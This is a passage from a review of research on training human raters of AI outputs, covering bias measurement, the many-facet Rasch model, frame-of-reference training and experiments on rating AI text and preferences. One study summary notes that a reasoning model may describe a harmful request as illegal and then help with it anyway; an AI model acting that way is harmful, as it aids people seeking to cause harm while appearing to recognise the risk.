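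Having raters judge the same items twice measures noise. Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to this by having each student judge the same answers once in pairs and once singly. A student's single scores implied the same verdict as their direct comparison in 60% of cases. Two different students gave the same verdict on a pair in 59% of cases, with a kappa of 0.40, so students agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with each other. The change of format probably accounts for some of the inconsistency, as the researchers argue, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Still, a trainer who saw only the 59% might have blamed conflicting standards and tried to teach a common one, when part of the problem was that individuals did not apply their own standards consistently.

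Regression looks for bias in ordinary labels, without special pairs. For a project worried about length, a simple version is:

log-odds of choosing the left answer = *a* + *b* × (difference in length) + *c* × (difference in quality)

Both differences are the left answer's value minus the right answer's. If *a* is above zero, raters favour the left side. If *b* is above zero, they favour longer answers even when quality is equal. An analyst can add terms for tone, lists or jargon in the same way.

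Regression on ordinary labels is only as good as its measure of quality. If quality is left out and longer answers tend to be better, even a perfect rater will appear biased towards length. Norman and colleagues used a plain correlation between the length difference and the verdict, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 models. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a bias towards length could be hidden if the longer answers were often worse. Regression is good for finding possible biases, but matched pairs are better for testing them.

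### Separating the answer from the rater

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, a low score may mean a poor answer, a demanding criterion or a severe rater. Examination boards have long used the many-facet Rasch model to tell these apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. In its simpler form, the equation is:

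log (*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ*ₙ − *δ*ᵢ − *ρ*ⱼ − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of *k* instead of the score just below it. On the right, *θ*ₙ is the quality of answer *n*, *δ*ᵢ is how hard it is to score well on criterion *i*, such as accuracy, and *ρ*ⱼ is the severity of rater *j*. The last term, *τ*ₖ, is how hard it is to move up to a score of *k* from the score just below it.

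Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion and step terms are zero. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 then has log-odds of 2 of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores, which is a probability of 88%. A severe rater with a severity of +1 has log-odds of zero, or a probability of 50%. An analyst who has estimated both severities can assign the answer the same quality whichever rater scored it.

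The equation has no term for a rater's consistency, so analysts judge it from the residuals, the gaps between the scores a rater gave and the scores the fitted model predicts for her. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses residuals this way to check how well the model fits human and machine ratings of summaries. Residuals also help a trainer tell a severe but steady rater, whose residuals are small, from an erratic one, whose residuals are large. The steady rater may need only a correction to her scores, but subtracting average severity won't repair an erratic rater's scores, so she needs help with the task.

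These measures work only if raters score some of the same answers. If one rater scores only the first half of the answers and another only the second half, and the second half gets lower scores, nobody can tell whether the answers are worse or the rater is more severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with the overlaps spread across the whole group.

The researchers tested the model on 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. In the raw averages, the language model T5 scored highest among the AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that raw scores can lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

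Their evidence for that is weak, and they call the study a proof of concept. They fitted a separate model to each source because a combined one could not be estimated, and separate models do not automatically share a zero point. Most raters scored all 19 versions of each article they saw, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's scores about equally. Some of the reshuffling may come from how the models were fitted rather than from the raters.

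The model can also reveal a faulty scale that agreement statistics miss. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments. The language models agreed fairly well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.76. But the steps between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment. The original human raters had trouble with a similar question about genocide, and the dataset's creators reduced that question's five possible answers to two.

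The statistical model still can't detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater adds a point for length, the model counts that point as part of the quality of long answers. It also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, unless an analyst fixes the quality terms in advance. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's score at the value from human ratings, then measured the severity of language models against those scores. A trainer could do the same with expert reference ratings.

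### What a sound test of training measures

Klie and colleagues list four aims for a labelling process: the labels should be reproducible by different people, accurate, free of systematic error, and stable over time. A test of rater training should measure all four.

Accuracy has to be measured on reference items that the raters have not seen before. A rater who was told during the course which answer about wine stains was better may have memorised the verdict without learning the principle. The new items should look enough like real rating tasks that raters cannot pick them out.

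Matched pairs, in which one answer is a padded version of the other, show whether raters' bias toward longer answers has shrunk. The test should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains something useful. A warning about length could easily teach raters to prefer short answers, and if every longer answer in the test were padded, that new bias would look like an improvement.

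Agreement is still worth measuring, because a rise in both agreement and accuracy suggests that raters have become less noisy. Hayes and Krippendorff insist that agreement is meaningful only if raters work independently. If raters have just discussed the test items, their agreement shows only that they reached a consensus. If raters also state their confidence, a test can score it separately.

A test on the day of the course can't show whether the effect lasts, so the same measures need repeating after some weeks of ordinary work, again with new items.

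Finally, the test needs a control group of untrained raters, preferably assigned at random, because people improve with practice anyway. If trained raters go from 70% to 78% accuracy while untrained raters doing the same amount of work go from 70% to 76%, the training accounts for only two of those eight points. Effects this small are hard to detect. A study needs about 400 independent judgments in each group to reliably detect even a ten-point difference when accuracy is near 50%, and more if each rater supplies many of them.

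## Teaching raters a common standard in workplaces and medicine

Psychologists have tested rater training since at least the 1970s, mostly with people who appraise employees. At first, trainers described typical errors, such as leniency and halo, and told raters to avoid them. This changed raters' scores but often did not make them more accurate. Many researchers then turned to courses that teach raters what good and bad work look like. These courses have worked well in experiments on workplace appraisal, but results in medicine have been mixed.

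### Why warnings about errors fell short

Rater error training is a course on the mistakes that raters make. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, describe the usual contents. The trainer defines each error, shows with graphs and numbers how it distorts scores, and sometimes leads a discussion of how to avoid it. To prevent halo, for example, trainers tell raters to look for both good and bad features and not to form an overall impression, according to Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*.

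Researchers often judged such courses by the pattern of the scores. They counted it as less leniency if raters gave fewer high marks after training, and as less halo if a rater's marks for an employee's different qualities became less alike. Both patterns are easy to check because they don't require reference ratings, but neither shows whether the marks are accurate.

In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that error training changed the pattern of scores as intended but made the ratings less accurate. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, attributes such results to a new "response set", a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of what is being rated. Untrained raters tended to give similarly high marks across qualities, while trained raters gave lower marks that varied more, whether or not the employee's work varied.

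A manager might rate four shop assistants 7, 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 when they deserve 6, 6, 5 and 5, which is half a point too generous on average. If a course on leniency teaches him that managers give too many high marks, but not which of his own marks were too high, he might then give the same assistants 5, 4, 4 and 3. His average would now be 4, the middle of the scale, so he would no longer look lenient. But his marks would be 1.5 points too low on average, three times his earlier error.

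Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared error training with accuracy training among 108 raters who scored videotaped performances. Error training reduced halo, but only accuracy training made the ratings more accurate. Raters who received both did worse than those who received accuracy training alone, so the warnings in error training may have done some harm.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues got a better result from a combined course. They divided 85 psychology students into five groups of 15 to 19. Three groups each took a different course, a fourth took a course combining all three, and the fifth had no training. The students on the combined course came closest to the experts' ratings of how well an employee did his main tasks. The groups were small, and these students may have done better only because they were taught more. Students who had learned about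 rater errors, whether in the separate course or the combined one, did better on true-or-false questions about bias, but these questions didn't measure how accurately they rated.

### A frame-of-reference session

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative. Raters score examples, compare their scores with reference ratings from experts, and adopt the experts' standard. Stamovlis notes that Bernardin and Buckley recommended it especially for raters with idiosyncratic standards.

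A hotel might want its supervisors to rate receptionists from 1 to 5 on courtesy and problem-solving. The trainer starts with these separate qualities, called dimensions, and has the supervisors practise sorting behaviour between them. Greeting a guest by name is courtesy, and finding a spare key is problem-solving.

The trainer then describes examples at different levels. A receptionist who tells a guest whose shower is cold that nothing can be done earns a 1 for problem-solving. One who reports the fault but doesn't follow it up earns a 3. One who offers another room at once, and later checks that the guest is comfortable, earns a 5.

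Next, the supervisors watch a video and score it independently. In it, a charming receptionist apologises for the cold shower, jokes with the guest and promises to send someone, but never reports the fault. One supervisor gives her a 5 for problem-solving, another gives her a 4, and both write down their reasons.

The trainer reveals that the experts gave her a 1 for problem-solving because she did nothing about the shower. Her charm counts only towards courtesy, where it earns a 5. The supervisors discuss why their scores were higher, then rate another video, perhaps of a curt receptionist who moves the guest to a better room within minutes. If they give him a high mark for problem-solving and a low one for courtesy, they have started to use the experts' standard. The trainer repeats the cycle with new videos. The supervisors have practised keeping a good impression on one dimension from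 raising their marks on another, without anyone mentioning halo.

Frame-of-reference training may work by helping raters remember what they saw. Without clear categories, a supervisor may forget the details of a long video and fill in the form from a general impression. Training gives her categories she shares with other raters, so she can assign each action to a dimension and a level as she watches. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, tested this explanation in an experiment with 174 participants and found that trained raters were more accurate. That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that better memory was the reason.

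Practice may matter more than explaining the standard. In a later experiment with a stricter control group, repeated practice ratings alone made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Teaching raters the standard improved their agreement with each other but not their accuracy. Feedback and teaching the standard are hard to separate completely, because a rater who learns the right score after each attempt is also learning the standard by example. Still, a project that explains its standard without letting raters practise could increase agreement without improving accuracy.

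Written descriptions alone are an unreliable substitute for a training session. Clark and Rooney (2021), in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, asked two small groups of dog handlers and trainers to rate short videos of explosives search dogs. The raters first used a plain scale from 1 to 5, then one with a short description of each score. Agreement improved for some qualities, such as the dog's motivation, but stayed the same for control and fell for distraction. The comparison is rough because the raters saw different videos with each scale, in a fixed order. The descriptions also added little, since the top score for distraction meant "highly distracted". According to Eckman and colleagues, many AI raters start work with only written instructions.

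### How much training improves ratings

Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 29 earlier studies and divided rater training into four kinds. Its results for accuracy are effect sizes (*d*), the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters, measured in standard deviations.

| Training | What raters learn | Main result in 1994 |
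|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Which typical errors to avoid | Less halo or leniency |
| Performance dimension | What each quality on the form means | Less halo |
| Behavioural observation | How to notice and record what people do | More accurate ratings (*d* = 0.77) and observations (*d* = 0.49) |
| Frame-of-reference | What work at each level looks like | More accurate ratings (*d* = 0.83) |

Observation training looks almost as good as frame-of-reference training, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied it. They add that error training can reduce accuracy, depending on what the course emphasises.

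*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. Frame-of-reference training still improved accuracy, but the effect was 0.50, down from 0.83. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters at an effect of 0.50, compared with about 80% at 0.83. The later estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on more evidence.

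Part of the gap between the two estimates may come from how researchers measured accuracy. They usually calculate how far a rater's scores are from the experts', but some measures detect severity and others detect mistakes in ranking, so results for the same course can differ depending on the measure.

Much of this evidence comes from students who rated staged videos. Researchers use scripts because they need to know how good each performance is meant to be. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, a 1979 experiment with college students, used five- to nine-minute videos of actors, which were already common in such research. Forty years later, the students in Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' experiment, none of whom had ever had a job, watched a 30-minute video of a fictional office worker.

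Students may not respond to training as employees do. The same researchers repeated their experiment with 42 employees. Some ratings concerned behaviour beyond the worker's formal tasks, such as helping colleagues. Training made no difference to how accurately students rated this behaviour, but the combined course made employees more accurate at rating it.

A video also leaves out much of what makes appraisal hard for a real manager, who has to remember months of work and may have to face the employee after giving a low mark. AI raters have neither problem because they judge short outputs immediately, so in this respect the experiments are closer to their job than to the manager's. But scripts can make good and bad performances easy to tell apart, while an AI rater may have to choose between two similar answers.

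### Mixed results in medicine

Senior doctors often assess trainees by watching them work. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that tested whether training the assessors improved these assessments. Four reported an improvement and ten found no effect. Two of the four improvements were in the quality of written reports on trainees, so only two studies showed that doctors' scores became more accurate or more consistent with each other.

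The ten null results are weaker evidence against training than they look. Four concerned surgical skills, and two of these used the same 47 surgeons. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* describes their trial, which randomly assigned them to a frame-of-reference training video or no training before they rated trainees' stitches and knots. Another trial, of error training, had only eight surgeons, and its untrained raters already agreed well. The fourth compared a long course with a short one. Surgeons on the long course were 88% accurate and those on the short course 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant and the smaller group had only ten people.

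Most of the trials were probably too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, researchers need about 63 raters in each group. With 47 raters in total, they would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time. Vergis and colleagues report that only two of the 14 studies calculated in advance how many raters they needed, and one of those two did not recruit enough.

Small samples don't explain every disappointing result. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform tasks such as examining a patient, and the results were again mixed. One, a 2026 trial by Yeates and colleagues, included 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, the trained examiners watched an excellent and a borderline performance, read an explanation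 of the expected scores and discussed them. They were no more accurate overall than untrained examiners.

Yeates and colleagues did find that trained examiners scored borderline performances more accurately, and that the examiners whose scores were furthest from the rest moved closer to them. These were secondary results, which are more likely to be flukes than the main one. But they make sense, because most examiners can recognise an excellent student without help, whereas a borderline student may pass with one examiner and fail with another.

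In some studies, training made examiners stricter but no more accurate. Thampy and colleagues describe one in which 21 doctors scored videos of 242 medical students, with some of the doctors first attending a 90-minute frame-of-reference workshop. The trained doctors gave lower marks, but their scores were no closer to the expert panel's. Frame-of-reference training can therefore fail as error training can, by replacing one scoring habit with another.

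### When training works

The courses differ too much to compare cleanly, but some patterns are plausible. Training seems to help most when raters disagree about something they can see or hear. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports on training raters to use a form for assessing junior doctors as teachers. One item asks whether the doctor explicitly encouraged further learning, which an observer can listen for. The raters' intraclass correlation rose from 0.04, which is almost no agreement, to 0.64 after training, and exact agreement with an expert improved by 36%. Practice with the form may account for some of this gain.

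Raters also need enough practice to learn the standard. da Costa, Beckett and colleagues tested this in *Effect of standardized training* (2017), using a checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Reviewers use the checklist to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The researchers randomly assigned four doctoral students to minimal or intensive training, two to each. All four attended an hour's lecture. The intensive pair also received detailed rules for the kind of trial they would judge, practised on ten papers and discussed their answers with an experienced rater. The intensive training took about eight hours.

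Each pair then judged 56 trials on six items from the checklist. Across the items, kappa with the experts' reference ratings ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 for the minimally trained pair and from 0.41 to 0.90 for the intensively trained pair. The biggest gain was on missing patient data, which Cochrane reviewers tend to find the hardest item. But with only two students in each group, the intensively trained pair may just have been better at the task. One of the experts who produced the reference ratings had also trained that pair, so their scores partly measure how well they had learned his standard.

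The intensively trained pair agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.93 to 1, against 0 to 0.38 for the other pair. But agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy. One item covered whether the people who measured patients' results knew which treatment each patient had received. The intensively trained students gave identical answers on it for all 56 trials, yet their kappa with the experts was just 0.41. They had apparently learned a shared interpretation of the rule that differed from the experts'.

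A much shorter course produced no clear improvement. Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)*, studied a 30-item form for judging research that uses computers to analyse medical scans. Three raters scored 34 papers without training. Three others first scored three practice papers, then spent an hour with experts who explained how to interpret every item. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.393 without training and 0.433 with it. Both estimates have 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.1 to 0.65, which are too wide to show whether the training helped.

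The METRICS course had an hour for 30 items, or two minutes each, while the Cochrane students had eight hours for six items. The METRICS raters may have needed more time because they already had their own standards. Six other raters scored the same papers twice, about two months apart, and most were fairly consistent from one time to the next. This suggests that much of the disagreement between raters came from lasting differences in how they read the form, which a short explanation is unlikely to remove.

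Two trials using another medical form, on which senior doctors score a trainee's consultation with a patient, also suggest that intensive courses work better. In the first trial, by Holmboe and colleagues, doctors took a four-day course that included frame-of-reference training. Their agreement improved and was still better eight months later. Vergis and colleagues consider this the only high-quality study in their review.

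The other trial randomly assigned 31 doctors to attend a workshop immediately or later. The workshop covered all four kinds of training through lectures, videos and discussion. Four weeks afterwards, the intraclass correlation had risen from 0.40 to 0.43 for the trained doctors and from 0.43 to 0.53 for those still waiting, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained doctors were no more accurate, but they felt more confident in their ratings.

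The same researchers compared ratings of real consultations from the year before the workshop and the year after. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the typical error in a score stayed about the same. The trainees may have differed more from each other in the second year, which would raise the intraclass correlation even if the raters had not improved.

However, Thampy and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of a course and its effect. In one study, six raters trained for three days and still often marked excellent performances as average.

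Raters also have to believe the reference ratings. Thampy and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had compared their own scores with those of an expert panel. Some changed their standard, but others dismissed the panel's score because they found its reasons unconvincing. Examiners also engaged less with a video when they knew the panel's score in advance, which is a good reason to reveal it only after everyone has rated.

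## Rater training tested on AI outputs

Training for people who rate AI outputs can teach them a rule, such as to ignore an answer's tone, or teach them to spot errors, such as a summary that misreports its source. It can also try to reduce a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Five research teams, publishing between 2021 and 2025, tested training or feedback, mostly on rules and errors. None of them trained people to compare a chatbot's answers and then measured whether a bias had shrunk.

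### Teaching raters a rule

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a driving game instead of text. Participants watched a van move around a grid and compared pairs of short paths. The researchers had set the scoring rules and taught them to participants beforehand. In a simple version, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching a red marker adds 50 and ends the game.

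Suppose the van starts five moves from the marker. On path A, it makes three moves and picks up a coin, but ends six moves from the marker with no more coins on the way. On path B, it drives three moves straight towards the marker and ends two moves away. Path A has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. But the van can still finish with 45 points after path B, compared with at most 42 after path A.

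A rater could reasonably use a score-so-far rule and choose path A, or a final-score rule and choose path B. The final-score rule amounts to choosing the path with less regret, which is the number of points lost compared with perfect play. Path A has a regret of 3 and path B has a regret of 0.

Her rule matters because the mathematics of reward learning includes an assumption about it. Developers most often assume the score-so-far rule with some randomness:

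probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × *d*))

Here *d* is A's score so far minus B's, and *s* is how strongly people respond to a difference. If *s* is 1, a rater would be expected to choose path A 73% of the time. If she looks ahead and chooses B, a reward model trained on this assumption may give coins a negative value, because one coin is the only difference between the two scores. Other researchers have tried to solve this by changing the assumption to fit people better, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose.

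They tested three methods, each against a randomly assigned control group. The first displayed each path's score so far, or its regret, without telling people to use the number. This only tests the principle, since a real project that knew the correct score of every output would not need raters. The second trained people to follow one of the rules, and the third changed only the wording of the question.

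In the training, people played the game and learned to calculate the quantity their rule required. They compared six pairs of paths without guidance. The researchers then told them the rule, walked them through an example and gave them feedback on six more pairs. Next, the researchers warned them against certain ways of choosing, such as guessing which van would do better later, and gave them feedback on a last six pairs. People then rated 50 pairs alone, on a map they had not practised rating. The method resembles frame-of-reference training, but uses a formula in place of the experts' judgment.

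The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered towards that rule.

| Method | People per group | Score-so-far rule | Final-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then rating a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
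| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People who saw the numbers followed the rules about as closely as people who had taken the training. An AI company that shows raters a word count or a reward model's score on the rating screen might therefore steer them unintentionally.

Training had a much larger effect for the score-so-far rule, which few untrained people followed. The effect was smaller for the final-score rule because people tend to look ahead anyway. After training, people's choices matched the two rules equally often, even though those taught the score-so-far rule agreed with it less. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.2 for score so far and 6.3 for final score.

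So training can produce compliance without conviction, which suits raters who extend the designers' judgment but not a representative panel.

The size of the training effect is uncertain. Each group had only ten people, and the significance tests treated each person's 50 choices as independent. The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. People who had learned the score-so-far rule were asked which path had the highest score so far, while the control group was asked which path they preferred. The control group had also learned what the score so far was, and might have given much the same answers as the trained group if asked which path had the highest one.

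### Carrying the rule to a new task

A real project can't train raters on every kind of output they will see. In a follow-up experiment, people took the same training with the van and then rated a different game with different points, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids, gold nuggets and space junk.

The score-so-far rule carried over to the new game, where 86.3% of trained people's choices matched it, against 60.0% in the control group. The final-score rule did not carry over, matching 72.6% of trained people's choices and 72.9% of the control group's.

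Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired people out. Their survey supports this only weakly. On a scale from 1 (very easy to focus) to 7 (very difficult), people with the final-score rule averaged 2.4 and the score-so-far group averaged 1.2, so the final-score group found it harder to focus but still fairly easy. The final-score group also felt less able to work out the quantity they needed, rating themselves 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0, so the arithmetic may have been the obstacle. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but have not tested this.

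The harder rule is arguably closer to real AI rating, since raters of chatbot answers rarely have a rule as simple as adding up points, and they can't look up an answer's true score. The experiment shows that people can learn to apply a stated rule in a game with known rewards, but it is weak evidence that they can learn to judge text better.

The two rules also barely differ when a rater judges a single answer, which is how developers collect most preference labels for language models. The researchers expect the difference to matter more in long conversations. Suppose a user asks about a wine stain, and one assistant asks what the carpet is made of while another immediately recommends bleach. The assistant that asked has given no advice yet, but its eventual advice may be better. Raters need to know whether to judge the help given so far or the help they expect the conversation to lead to,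 and a project could teach them which to judge.

### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes far less effort than running a course. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", 65.2% of choices matched the score-so-far rule, compared with 54.8% when they asked which path people preferred. The gain was about half that from training, although the comparison is rough because the experiments used different people. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not increase the share of choices that matched the final-score rule.

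The researchers then added tunnels to the game. A van that enters one comes out of another at random, so a sensible decision can end badly. A rater could now judge either the decision itself or where the van happened to end up. The question about decision-making did not help here either. The share of choices that matched a judgment of the decision fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

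Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van had ended up. The share of choices matching that rule rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. But on a measure that also accounts for how strongly a rule favours each path, the wording unintentionally moved people significantly towards judging the decision.

The researchers had chosen the original wordings by proposing candidates and voting on them, which is probably more care than many projects take. Even so, only one question clearly had the effect they wanted. A project that rewrites its question should test the new wording on a few raters before using it for thousands of labels.

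### Learning to spot errors

Questions about who wrote a text have a correct answer, as the driving game did with its points. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed American crowdworkers stories, local news articles and recipes, half written by people and half by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now long out of date. Each worker judged five passages. Workers without training were right 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, yet they said they were sure in about half of their answers.

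In their explanations, workers mentioned spelling, grammar, style and other matters of form nearly twice as often as the meaning of the text. GPT-3 wrote fluently, so these features did little to help workers identify its text. Workers even drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three short forms of training on 1,170 new workers. Some read instructions telling them to look for repetition and false statements. Others practised on three passages and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each guess. The rest practised on three pairs of texts, each with one human and one machine text from the same starting point, and picked out the machine's.

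Practice on single passages worked best and was the only training with a statistically significant effect, but it raised accuracy only to about 55%, or one more correct answer in every 20. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, though none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. The researchers suggest that the examples helped with stories by correcting the belief that machines can't be creative.

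The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the untrained workers had done the task in an earlier round. Differences between the people who signed up each time could account for some of a five-point gain. Still, the study had 130 workers for each combination of training and type of text, which makes a large hidden benefit unlikely. Three practice passages are very little training, so the result does not show what several hours would achieve.

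More examples do not necessarily help. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning a model had written after a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs, and predicted whether its answer would be safe. One group had access to 100 examples labelled with the correct outcome, while the other had only the instructions and an overview of how models refuse requests. Both groups judged the same 60 cases.

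The students with the examples did slightly worse, with an average F1 score of 0.52 against 0.57 for those without. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of safe answers a rater found with the share of her "safe" predictions that were correct. Accuracy was 76% with the examples and 78% without, but accuracy is less informative because most answers in such datasets were unsafe, so a rater could score well by always predicting "unsafe".

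The gap in agreement was larger. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters, was 0.290 with the examples and 0.502 without. With only seven people, neither difference shows that the examples did harm. In interviews afterwards, students described relying on clues such as the length of the reasoning, which did not predict safety. If each student found a different false pattern in the examples, they would agree less.

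The study tested access to examples more than teaching. Nobody explained the labels or gave the students feedback on practice attempts. One student found the examples intuitive enough not to look back at them. Another spent over an hour on them without finding a strategy.

Training may also have had little to teach because the text lacked the evidence students needed. They reported that the reasoning rarely showed whether the answer would be safe, and a model could describe a request as illegal and then help with it anyway.

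### Feedback over weeks and months

Short experiments leave out much of what good projects give raters, such as feedback on their work and a chance to ask questions. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process at Amazon that included such support. Professional linguists read AI summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings and marked each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the original conversation. After a practice session, they did several pilot rounds. In each round, two linguists judged every item, and the researchers compared their answers, gave them individual feedback and revised the guidelines.

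The researchers write that kappa "increased from 0.1 to 0.3" after the extra training. The final kappas ranged from 0.25 to 0.53, depending on the type of judgment and the dataset, so they may mean that kappa rose by between 0.1 and 0.3. Agreement was still only fair to moderate. The study had no untrained group, so the feedback, the clearer guidelines or practice could each explain the rise. For one judgment, whether a summary stayed on topic, several rounds of feedback did not raise agreement enough, so the researchers merged the five-point scale into two categories.

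Written explanations were the most useful part of the process. The linguists had to explain every sentence they marked as inconsistent, and the explanations showed that some linguists were marking sentences as false when they were only incomplete or off topic. The trainers could then correct that misunderstanding. This did not eliminate the false alarms, and the researchers later removed the remaining ones themselves. The linguists did not explain the sentences they marked as consistent, so reviewing the explanations could not reveal errors they had missed.

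*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues at IBM, 2025) followed two groups of workers for about a year. The workers created conversations to test systems that look up documents and answer from them. They wrote questions, checked whether the documents were relevant, and corrected the system's answers, so rating was only part of the job.

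Seven workers inside the company could message the researchers, meet them and get personal replies. Another 40 worked for an outside firm and communicated with the researchers only through an intermediary. The researchers met the intermediary weekly, but the firm decided how to pass on the researchers' comments. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy for the system.

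| Average per conversation | Direct feedback: pilot → main task | Indirect feedback: pilot → main task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with their answers | 3.7 → 7.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Answers that needed correcting | 1.5 → 7.0 | 1.1 → 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 → 17.1 | 4.5 → 7.3 |

The groups started close together, and both produced harder conversations afterwards, but the group with direct feedback changed much more. Part of the gap comes from the length of the conversations. The direct group corrected 92% of its answers in the main task and the other group 71%, which is a proportionally smaller difference than 7.0 against 3.0. The outside firm had already rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations, so the figures for indirect feedback cover only the better conversations.

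In a later review, 87% of the direct group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the other group's. However, the reviewers were the internal workers, who also reviewed their own group's work.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. Five of the seven internal workers had at least five years in the job, while most of the external workers who answered a survey had less than three. IBM paid the internal group by the hour and the external group for each accepted conversation, so the internal workers could take extra time without losing money when the researchers asked for longer and harder conversations. The researchers also added hints and a checklist to the software after the pilot, which could have improved both groups' work even without feedback.

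One survey result suggests that practice without direct feedback can leave a misunderstanding in place. All seven internal workers described the steps of the task in the right order, but three of the ten external workers who had made more than 100 conversations got the order wrong. The researchers used the internal group's questions to improve the guidelines and tutorial videos. These questions often exposed the same problems that later appeared in the external group's work, so a company that can't speak to all its raters could still learn a lot by speaking to a few of them.

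### Trying to reduce a bias

Clark and colleagues came closest to training people against a bias. In written instructions, they told workers what to look for and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. This resembles rater error training, and like most such training it did not clearly improve accuracy. But the warning was short and easy to skip. The two kinds of practice drew workers' attention to content, so they may have reduced the reliance on style, even though accuracy rose very little.

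Tang and colleagues found a different bias and changed the task instead of training the raters. They first asked linguists to score each summary's completeness from 1 to 5. As the linguists read more summaries of the same conversation, their idea of what a good one should contain kept changing, so the order of the summaries affected the scores. Some linguists had to revise earlier scores. The researchers then had each linguist first list the conversation's key points and check every summary against that list. A summary that covered three of four points scored 0.75. The researchers recommend this method, but they give no figures for how much it reduced the effect of order.

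The same approach might work for preference labels. Before seeing either answer, a rater could write down what a good answer about the wine stain needs, such as a method that is safe for wool. She would then have something besides length to compare the answers on. Writing the list would add time to every item, which a training course does not.

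## Making raters aware of their own biases

Telling raters about their biases and relying on them to correct their own judgments is easier than redesigning the task. It often fails, though, because people rarely notice their own biases and can't easily tell how much to adjust for them. Training has worked better when people practised and learned how biased their own answers were, but the evidence comes from puzzles and a business exercise, not from ratings of AI outputs.

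### What it takes to correct a bias

A father is judging a school cake competition that his daughter has entered. He wants to be fair, so he tries to correct his score for her cake. In 1994 the psychologists Wilson and Brekke set out what such a correction requires. He has to notice that being her father affects his score, and he has to know the direction and size of the effect. He may assume he was too generous when he was already too strict for fear of looking unfair. Even if he is right that he was too generous, he may take off three points when he had added only one, which leaves her score two points too low. He also has to want to correct the score, and he needs enough attention to do it, which is hard while tasting twenty cakes and chatting to other parents.

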